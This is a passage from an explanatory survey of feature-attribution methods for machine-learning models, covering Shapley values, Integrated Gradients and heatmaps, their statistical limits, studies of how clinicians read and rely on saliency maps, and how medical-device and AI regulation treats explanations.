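For larger changes, a user can run the model on the changed input. With one extra query, an applicant can see how a €5,000 raise would change the output, and an auditor can see the output without a watermark. This requires no theory of attribution, but the user has to specify which features change, by how much, and which output matters.

More queries are necessary when the question covers a whole range of values. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than L times the change in a feature, and that an auditor wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values in that range. This test never raises a false alarm, and they give its sensitivity as

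1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 0.92. If the effect appears only at the very edge of the range, the interval in which a query can detect it may be half as wide, and the auditor needs about eleven queries. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the estimate is roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. The auditor also needs a value for L, which is rarely known for a large network.

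### Deleting a token or masking a superpixel

The theorem depends on the model being free to behave differently near the input than near the baseline. The effect of deleting a token or masking a superpixel is a different question, because either change moves that feature all the way to the baseline. With only one feature and one fixed baseline x′, completeness makes the score exactly f(x) − f(x′), which is the effect of removing the feature.

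Interactions between features can make a feature's score very different from the effect of removing it. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two cues is present and 0 otherwise. When an input contains both cues, each cue's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders in which the cues can be added. Each cue raises the output by 1 if added first and lowers it by 1 if added second, so both Shapley values are 0. Yet deleting just one of the cues changes the output from 0 to 1.

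Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. A criterion is either in force or not, so a theorem about continuous values does not directly apply. The conclusion is still unsafe, because a criterion that helps in some combinations and harms in others can also score close to zero. Running the analysis without that criterion would have shown whether removing it changed the hazard ratio.

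Replacing a word is closer to what the theorem covers than deleting one. A nurse might ask how the urgency score would change if "mild" were "severe", but the score for "mild" relative to a mask does not involve "severe". Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem only for continuous features, though they remark that they could extend the proof to features with more than a few discrete values. For images, the theorem is much more relevant to whether a slightly brighter opacity would change the diagnosis than to what happens when a mask hides the opacity.

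### From the model to the world

Researchers often use attributions to learn about a disease, a market or some other phenomenon, as well as about the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference fails even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Good predictions show that the model's outputs match the outcomes, and a faithful explanation describes the model, but neither shows that the model reaches its outputs in the way the phenomenon produces the outcomes.

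Three cases support the argument. The easiest to detect is that of the COVID-19 detectors that relied on laterality markers, because their performance fell on X-rays from other hospitals. The heatmaps highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so recognizing that the markers were irrelevant to the disease required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

In the next case, sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital that can supply data. A model that uses position and a model that uses signs of disease then make identical predictions on all available X-rays, so testing at more hospitals cannot distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones would distinguish them, but researchers would have to create one by editing an image or find a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. Either way, they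 need knowledge of the disease or the hospital that they can't get from the model.

In the last case, no feature is misleading, and two models match the phenomenon on every possible input but compute their outputs differently. Similarly, one program can add the numbers from 1 to n one by one while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. At most one of the models works the way the phenomenon does. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a model computes, so they give both models the same scores and cannot show which one, if either, does.

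Oh and Jin accept that attributions can suggest hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work. Even a hypothesis needs outside support, such as existing theory or an experiment that could refute it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic. It compares explanations to idealised scientific models, which can give insight even though they are partly false, and points out that interpretable models simplify the world too. But it holds that explanations have this value only if they are properly validated and we know where they depart from the truth. This defence answers the complaint that explanations are only approximate, but not Oh and Jin's objection, which applies even when an explanation is exact.

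Business researchers often use attribution scores to draw conclusions about the world rather than the model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 papers that cite SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used either method to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. One paper claimed to show which smartphone features customers prefer. Another told hotel managers to plan their services around the factors SHAP had identified as drivers of guest satisfaction.

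To check such claims, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which they knew each feature's marginal effect, the change in the outcome for a one-unit change in the feature. They chose conditions that favour the methods, with linear effects, independent features and accurate models. SHAP and LIME scores still often failed to match the marginal effects and sometimes had the opposite sign. The match worsened with more features.

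A feature's SHAP score depends on both how strongly the feature acts and how far its value is from average. Suppose a linear model predicts that guest satisfaction rises by 2 points for each extra point of cleanliness, and the average hotel scores 5 for cleanliness. Cleanliness then gets a SHAP score of 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 for a hotel rated 4, and 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 for a hotel rated 8. A manager who reads the −2 as the effect of cleanliness would wrongly conclude that cleaner rooms lower guest satisfaction.

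Dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average recovers the 2 points in this example. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helps in general, as does averaging explanations over several accurate models, but neither fully solves the problem. Combining SHAP with LIME did not help. They also point out that a marginal effect is only descriptive unless further assumptions make it causal, such as that the data omit no relevant variable.

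A high score does not show that a feature is statistically associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give non-zero scores to suppressors, which are features that improve a model's predictions without being associated with the outcome themselves. For example, the empty corner of an X-ray can help a model correct for exposure. A researcher could mistake such a feature for a sign of disease.

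### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Equally good models can also have different attributions. In the example of the two boxes that nurses always tick together, one model might read only the "fever" box and another only the "raised temperature" box, and their outputs would agree for every patient. With marginal replacement, the first model's scores for a patient with both boxes ticked are ½ for "fever" and 0 for "raised temperature", and the second model's scores are the reverse. Each explanation is faithful to its model, and the data cannot show which model is better.

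Retraining a network with a new random seed can also change its attribution maps. In the 2026 study *Signal or noise?*, accurate networks for classifying electrocardiograms differed only in their seeds, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52. For sinus rhythm, the normal heartbeat, the correlation was 0.57, although only a few segments of the recording should matter. The study cites implementation invariance, the principle that networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions. Two accurate networks can still respond differently to many inputs, so the principle doesn't require their maps to match. Each map could therefore be right about its own network despite the low correlation.

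In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related result about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. Suppose training can produce one good model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. If the ranking reflects each model, it must change when retraining replaces one with the other. If it stays the same, it must be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied. No method can therefore rank every feature, reflect each model and remain stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

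One remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features that the average cannot separate. When one feature is more important than another on average, this makes their ranking reverse less than 1% of the time. But the average describes a group of models. A lender who has to explain a refusal should explain the one model that made the decision, even if retraining might have produced a different reason.

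Comparing models can show when attributions are not enough to support a conclusion about the world. If equally accurate models rely on different features, the data alone do not establish which feature matters. Agreement between models is limited evidence that a feature matters, because they may all have learned the same confounding feature, such as the position of the patients.

### Sets of regions that preserve a prediction

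Some researchers have tried to attach a guarantee to a more modest claim. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, turn an attribution into a set of regions that should be enough to preserve the predicted class. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold on held-out examples so as to control the error rate on new ones. For a confidence level of 95%, the procedure is as follows:

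1. Compute an attribution for every image in a calibration set.
2. For each of these images, find the highest threshold at which the features scoring above it still produce the original class, with a fixed baseline in place of all the others.
3. Choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95% of the images.
4. In a new image, keep every feature that scores at least this much.

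One version of the method keeps whole superpixels that contain enough high-scoring pixels. The table shows this version's results at 95% confidence. FastSHAP trains a network to estimate Shapley values quickly.

| Dataset | Image kept, FastSHAP | Class preserved, FastSHAP | Image kept, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 24% | 93% | 95% |
| Dogs and cats | 36% | 95% | 96% |
| Imagenette | 37% | 96% | 96% |
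| Pet breeds | 57% | 91% | 96% |
| Playing cards | 66% | 97% | 99% |
| Flowers | 95% | 93% | 96% |

A user learns almost nothing from a set that covers 95% of the image, even if the guarantee holds. Users can get smaller sets by accepting more errors. On the animal photographs, the FastSHAP sets covered 49% of the image at 99% confidence and 14% at 85%.

On three datasets, the sets preserved the class in clearly fewer than 95% of images. One probable reason is that the proof assumes a sufficient set stays sufficient when regions are added, which does not always have to be true of a network. For example, a network might label an image "terrier" when only the dog's ears are visible, change the label to "spaniel" when a patch of coat is added, and return to "terrier" once more of the dog is visible.

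The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so a hospital that buys a new scanner would have to calibrate again. It holds only on average over images, so the error rate can be higher for a particular group of patients. The result also depends on the baseline. A set can be sufficient without being necessary, as in the loan model that refuses if either cue is present.

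Calibration takes the most work. Alkhatib and Lowry used between 936 and 3,188 images per dataset and needed an attribution for each, which is slow with KernelSHAP. After that, a new image requires only its own attribution and a comparison with the threshold.

### Language models trained for attribution

Another approach is to change the model so that its attributions have a clearer meaning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Two of the conditions they require an attribution to meet are agreement and validity. Agreement means the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. Validity means training has prepared the model for that intervention.

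Masked training is meant to make attribution scores valid. Most language models learn to predict the next token, so they aren't trained on text with gaps. Steerling-8B instead learns to restore masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies randomly between 0 and 1 across blocks of text, so the training data includes texts with few gaps and texts with many. Masking a word in a prompt therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on, which removes a major cause of missingness bias.

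Even when a model has seen the mask token in training, the effect of masking a word is not easy to interpret. The model has learned to guess masked words from their context, so masking "stiff" before "neck" may change its output little, as with conditional replacement.

Madsen and colleagues score tokens using Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline. Training on masked text covers both ends of the path, the mask and the word, but not the embeddings between them. Standard Integrated Gradients also moves all tokens along the path together, so the scores sum to the effect of masking the whole prompt and need not predict the effect of masking one word. The paper's four interpretability metrics test how the model represents concepts, and none compares token scores with the effects of masking. There is therefore better evidence that the masked baseline is a valid input than that the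 scores match those effects.

There is a stronger case that attribution scores match the effect of removal when the scores are for concepts, such as "election law" or a formal tone. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into contributions from labelled concepts, contributions from unlabelled ones and a remainder. The raw score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of these parts. If a concept contributes 1.2 to a token's score of 6, removing that contribution at this point lowers the score to 4.8. The label can still be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The predicted change would then be right, but a reader would misunderstand its cause.

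These properties have to be built in during training. For Steerling-8B, the team created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The part of the network that handles concepts contains 4% of its parameters. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average of comparable open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. An auditor explaining an existing model cannot add masked training without changing the model. Fine-tuning on masked text is possible, but Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from it than from training with masks from the start.

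## How people read highlighted words and image regions

Software turns attribution scores into colours, and readers infer from the colours what the model did. Either step can introduce errors, even when every score is correct.

### From scores to colours

Many programs stretch the colour scale so that the highest score in each input gets the strongest colour. If the highest-scoring word scores 0.40 in one triage note and 0.04 in another, both words are equally dark, although one contributed ten times as much as the other. Using the same scale for all inputs avoids this. In an experiment on highlighted words, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*) divided every score by 0.405, the largest in their data. This let readers compare sentences, but anyone who took the darkest colour to mean a score of 1 would still have been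 wrong.

One extreme pixel in an image can make everything else look blank. A common remedy is to cap the colour scale. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, capped theirs at the 99.5th percentile. In a 320 × 320 pixel image, the top 512 pixels then share the strongest colour, even if some score far higher than others.

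Cut-offs such as "top five regions" can also mislead users by showing too many regions or too few. If one region scores 0.50 and no other scores more than 0.03, outlining the top five makes four trivial regions look important. If twenty regions score 0.04 each, the same display leaves out fifteen that matter just as much as the five it outlines.

Many displays also leave out negative scores. Suppose two X-rays have identical positive scores that sum to 0.6. One has no negative scores, so its output is 0.6 above the baseline. The other has negative scores that sum to −0.5, so its output is only 0.1 above the baseline. With the negative scores hidden, the two heatmaps are the same, and a radiologist cannot see that parts of the second image counted strongly against the diagnosis.

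Such choices may affect diagnoses as well as impressions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one study, 16 clinicians were more accurate with activation maps from lower layers of a network, shown in traditional colours, than with maps from higher layers.

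No colour scheme can show which property of a highlighted region affected the model's output. A highlight over a white patch in the lung could reflect the patch's brightness, texture or outline. In the note "girl, 4, fever two days", a highlighted "4" does not show whether the model read the number as an age. If the colours leave out the sign of the attribution, they also do not show whether the "4" raised or lowered the predicted urgency. Readers have to guess, and a doctor will naturally assume that the model used the same property a doctor would.

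### How neighbouring words change a highlight

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether people read the colour of a word independently of the words around it. They recruited 100 lay English speakers and told them that a model was deciding whether sentences stated facts. Each participant saw 150 Wikipedia sentences with coloured words and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were random for 64 participants and showed SHAP scores from a real model for the other 36.

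The word's own colour had by far the strongest influence on the rating, but the colours of its neighbours also affected it. With random colours, a darker word on the left raised the rating if the two words formed a phrase, such as "New York", and the rated word was moderately dark. A darker neighbour outside the phrase lowered the rating. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right, and its direction depended on how dark the rated word was. A designer therefore can't cancel these effects with a simple adjustment to the colours.

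A word's length and capitalisation significantly affected how important participants rated it, but its position in the sentence did not. Ratings also changed as participants worked through the 150 sentences. Earlier work had found that people may rate longer words as more important, so "breathlessness" could seem to matter more than "rash" in a triage note even if both have the same score.

Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting. The participants were not clinicians, and their ratings had no consequences. Colouring whole phrases would prevent a conflict between "New" and "York", but it would also hide any real difference between their scores.

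### What clinicians say they prefer

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (October 2026), Khan, Adams and colleagues surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about a system that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery, which takes place close to vital nerves and blood vessels. The surgeons saw one still image with five kinds of additional information and rated each kind for satisfaction, accuracy, detail, understanding and usefulness.

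| Additional information | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Certainty map, coloured by how sure the system is of each area | 4.18 |
| Certainty score, a percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images, as a percentage | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The saliency map scored significantly lower than both certainty displays, but not significantly lower than the similar images or the outlines with no additional information. When the surgeons ranked the five displays by preference, the similar images came last and the saliency map second last. Neither ranked significantly higher than the outlines alone.

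Some surgeons said that the saliency map showed where the system was "looking" but not whether it was confident, and that they did not see how it would help with training or decisions. The criticism about confidence applies to attributions in general, because the scores do not measure it. Another complaint was that the map highlighted the most obvious borders and neglected the transitional areas, where surgery is most dangerous. This complaint may not apply to real attributions, because the researchers drew the map by hand with invented values. They also used dark blue for the most important regions, although many heatmaps use blue for the least important.

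Users' preference for an explanation doesn't show whether it protects them from mistakes. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box around the finding combined with a written report and rated this combination highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all the explanation methods tested, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

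In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and safety. The table shows how many studies, covering all kinds of explanation, measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Understandability | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

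Most of these studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight of the 51 to have a low risk of bias. One of the eight tested what 27 ophthalmologists understood about six types of AI output. The ophthalmologists often overestimated how much they understood, so a high rating for understandability is weak evidence that people understood the explanation.

Summaries can also make ratings look better than they were. The review reports high satisfaction and perceived usefulness for a tool that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), which appears to be the same study, reports low usefulness ratings and negative comments about the tool's saliency maps. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions also did not significantly improve performance on average.

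### Whether explanations improve decisions

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction with an explanation to people who see the same prediction alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled such comparisons, with 7,706 participants in total. The 27 articles in this meta-analysis covered many classification tasks, not only medical ones. The results are standardised mean differences:

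SMD = (mean performance with explanations − mean performance without) / standard deviation.

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 corresponds to 0.9 points.

| Comparison with AI predictions alone | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
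| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Feature attributions thus had a small positive effect on average. The kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so the table does not show that attributions work better than examples. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, and the overall effect was no longer significant when Haag excluded the high-risk ones. Compared with no AI support, predictions with explanations had an SMD of 0.52, so most of the improvement seems to come from the predictions.

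In an experiment described in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and to 88.5% when the heatmaps were added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanations were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect on diagnosis, although most of that rise came before the surgeons saw the heatmaps.

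Results vary widely among studies of clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), another review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

Few studies have tested heatmaps in real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 while treating patients and did not change their diagnoses. Another study that used Grad-CAM reported significantly better diagnosis across three centres. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that the clinical setting, the specialty and the design of the explanation affect the outcome.

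### When the advice is wrong

Developers and regulators have hoped that explanations would help people notice a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Participants read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

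Each clinician first diagnosed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. The researchers then randomly assigned the clinicians to see six cases with either AI predictions alone or predictions and heatmaps. A standard model made the predictions for three of these cases, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
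|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study did not clearly show that heatmaps protect clinicians, but a moderate benefit remains possible. Even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would have been less accurate with the biased model and heatmaps than without AI.

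In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density. To detect the bias, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlight was on bone, infer that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and realise that the prediction was based on age. This is hard because a heatmap shows only locations. The ribs also overlap the lungs on a frontal chest X-ray, so a highlight on a rib can look like a highlight on diseased lung.

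In a 2024 experiment with 220 US physicians, the type of explanation affected how readily they followed advice from a simulated AI system. The physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with the system's advice, which was wrong for two of them. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray. The other saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

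| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped significantly when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference was not significant, but that comparison included far fewer cases. Physicians also spent less time on the advice when they saw boxes, and they followed it faster whether it was right or wrong. Their usefulness ratings for the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, despite the difference in performance.

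Over-reliance, which means following advice too readily even when it is wrong, does not necessarily make an explanation harmful overall. Taken at face value, the figures in the table mean that boxes raise accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice is correct and lower it by 2.5 points when it is wrong. They would therefore raise average accuracy whenever more than a quarter of the advice was correct. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and a missed pneumothorax can do far more harm than an unnecessary second scan. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether boxes increase over-reliance compared with advice alone.

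In an experiment described by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical information reduced their over-reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. An eye-tracking study found that physicians did not look at saliency explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe, which suggests that they were not using the explanations to check the advice.

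Some evidence points in the other direction. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. Lower trust would count against an explanation in many surveys, but it is the desired result when the advice is wrong.

### Why the right organ can accompany the wrong diagnosis

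Suppose a model labels a white patch in the lung as pneumonia when the cause is a collapsed part of the lung. The patch produced the output, so a faithful heatmap will highlight it. Because the error is in the label rather than the location, the highlight will look as convincing as it would for a correct diagnosis.

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Depending on the model and the test site, between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were false positives. For each flagged finding, the researchers calculated how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

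enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers.

If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 96% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. An evenly coloured heatmap has an enrichment of 1.

For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong findings. At the training hospital, a randomly chosen correct finding had higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time, about the same as chance. The model's confidence was higher for the correct finding 65% of the time.

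Enrichment was somewhat informative in Vietnam, where the figure rose to 62%. Much of this came from differences between types of finding, because some types had both more concentrated heatmaps and fewer false positives. Within a single type, the median was only 53%. Keeping the half of the findings with the highest enrichment reduced the share of false positives from 56.6% to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42.1%. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment slightly increased that share, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

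Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for a finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. Their measure is coarse, though, because it would count a highlight on the healthy lung as fully plausible, while a radiologist might notice that it was on the wrong side. The study shows that a heatmap on the chest is poor evidence of a correct diagnosis. It had no human readers, so it does not show that radiologists can never detect an error from a heatmap.

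### When a highlight helps

A highlight is most useful when it directs readers to evidence that they can judge for themselves but might have overlooked. For example, a physician who knows where to look can check a bone for a small rib fracture in seconds. In the experiment with 220 physicians, among those who received correct advice about a rib fracture, 64% of those who saw a box diagnosed it, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. For a collapsed right lung, both groups reached 97%, so the box had little room to help. These are only two cases, but they fit the idea that a highlight saves searching.

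*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared the same X-rays with and without annotations. Physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from annotations that showed where the suggested condition was visible. All the advice was correct, so the result does not show whether highlights help people reject bad advice.

Radiologists drew the boxes in the experiment with 220 physicians. The results therefore show the benefit of well-placed boxes, and an attribution method will provide the same benefit only if its highlights are equally well placed. A highlight can help even if it does not describe the model's computation, because a physician who finds a fracture inside the highlighted region has good evidence for the diagnosis.

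Other kinds of explanation encourage readers to compare alternatives. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps or layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps. Participants rated the counterfactual images higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a smaller study, showing 16 clinicians similar cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But in the experiment with 220 physicians, typical examples did worse than boxes, so examples do not always improve decisions.

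Text can be just as quick to check. If a language model answers that the Cassini probe launched in 1997 and the display highlights that date in the supplied passage, the reader can immediately see that the passage supports the answer, although the model may have produced the date from memory. But if the highlight is on a faint texture that no radiologist recognises as a sign of disease, the reader cannot check it this way and can only trust the model or ignore it.

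## Attributions in medicine, lending and legal duties to explain

In a hospital, a clinician usually receives the attribution and can look at the highlighted region and judge it herself. A loan applicant rarely sees attribution scores. She gets a letter with a few reasons, which the lender may have taken from an attribution, and she cannot run the model to check them.

### Heatmaps compared with experts' outlines

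Many clinical studies have used heatmaps to show where a disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested this use on chest X-rays in which experts had marked collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) or pneumonia. They trained classifiers only on whether each image showed the disease, computed eight kinds of heatmap, and treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the marked area. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if every pixel inside the area scores higher than every pixel outside it.

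| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

On both datasets, seven of the eight kinds of heatmap did not locate the disease significantly better than the average marking, which is the same for every patient and ignores the individual X-ray. The exception was XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over segments of the image. But XRAI's heatmaps changed too little when the researchers randomised the network's weights, and no method passed all of their tests.

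The networks trained to locate disease had an advantage because they learned from the experts' markings. This advantage does not weaken Arun and colleagues' advice to use such a network if the clinician needs to know where the disease is.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, is a broader comparison. It covered seven methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which is expected because it computes only a coarse grid of scores. Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident.

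In their 2026 study of classifiers at new hospitals, Chapagai and colleagues used 520 findings for which radiologists had also marked the most representative point. They counted a hit if the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the reference outline. Radiologists hit 88.8% of the outlines, Grad-CAM on a convolutional network 57.5%, and Grad-CAM on a vision transformer 38.1%. Results also varied widely by finding. For the convolutional network, the hit rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5% for thickening of the lung's lining at the Vietnamese hospitals. With a 10 × 10 grid, a heart is easier to hit than a thickened lining, which may be only a thin strip.

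A heatmap that misses an outlined finding may still be right about the model, because a classifier might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors have already inserted. Part of the gap also comes from findings the model overlooked, where a heatmap has little to highlight. At the US hospital outside the training data, the convolutional network's hit rate was 54% for all outlined findings and 69% for those it had flagged.

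Evaluations of heatmaps also depend on what the heatmaps are compared with. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, compared heatmaps with eye-tracking data from five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM heatmaps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as other radiologists' gaze did. But radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule things out, so where they look does not reliably show where disease is.

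A heatmap that locates disease poorly could still warn users of errors if it looked different when the model was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by fitting an error detector on data from the training hospital, using the model's confidence with and without a measure of how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. Adding the heatmap measure never helped appreciably. At the Vietnamese hospitals, it made the detector for the convolutional network worse, because concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam.

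Some failures leave no heatmap to inspect. At the second US hospital, the convolutional network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs (oedema) fell from 42% to below 1%. The network still ranked patients with oedema well above most others, but the threshold for flagging a finding no longer suited the images. A clinician who sees heatmaps only for flagged findings would have seen almost no oedema heatmaps for these patients, but testing the network on labelled local X-rays would have revealed the problem.

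### The false-hope argument and what device regulators ask for

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians justified trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. One reason they gave is that clinicians still have to guess which property of a highlighted region the model used. They recommended thorough validation inside and outside the hospital as a more direct way to make models safe, and warned against making explanations a condition for clinical use.

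*Beware explanations from AI in health care* reaches a similar conclusion by considering regulation. Many AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved use models that nobody can interpret directly, so a duty to explain them would in practice mean supplying post-hoc explanations.

Others think this standard is too demanding. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues that an explanation need only be sufficient for doctors and patients to understand what the output means for care, and that the minimum should depend on the risks of each clinical situation. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that explanations are incomplete, but it does not justify a heatmap that fails at the task the clinician uses it for. The trials with clinicians suggest that a highlight can be enough for directing attention but not for deciding whether to believe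 a diagnosis.

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A woman deciding whether to have a biopsy might want to know how often the system is wrong for women her age and what would happen if she waited, but she cannot learn either from a heatmap of her mammogram.

Device regulators have mostly asked for information about the product rather than an attribution for each output. In joint principles from 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. "When available" allows for models whose logic nobody can state. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.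 Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so adding a heatmap to an X-ray classifier would not exempt it.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Many AI medical devices will count as high-risk, and the requirement will apply to them from 2 August 2028. The requirement does not prescribe heatmaps or any other method.

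### Reasons for refusing a loan

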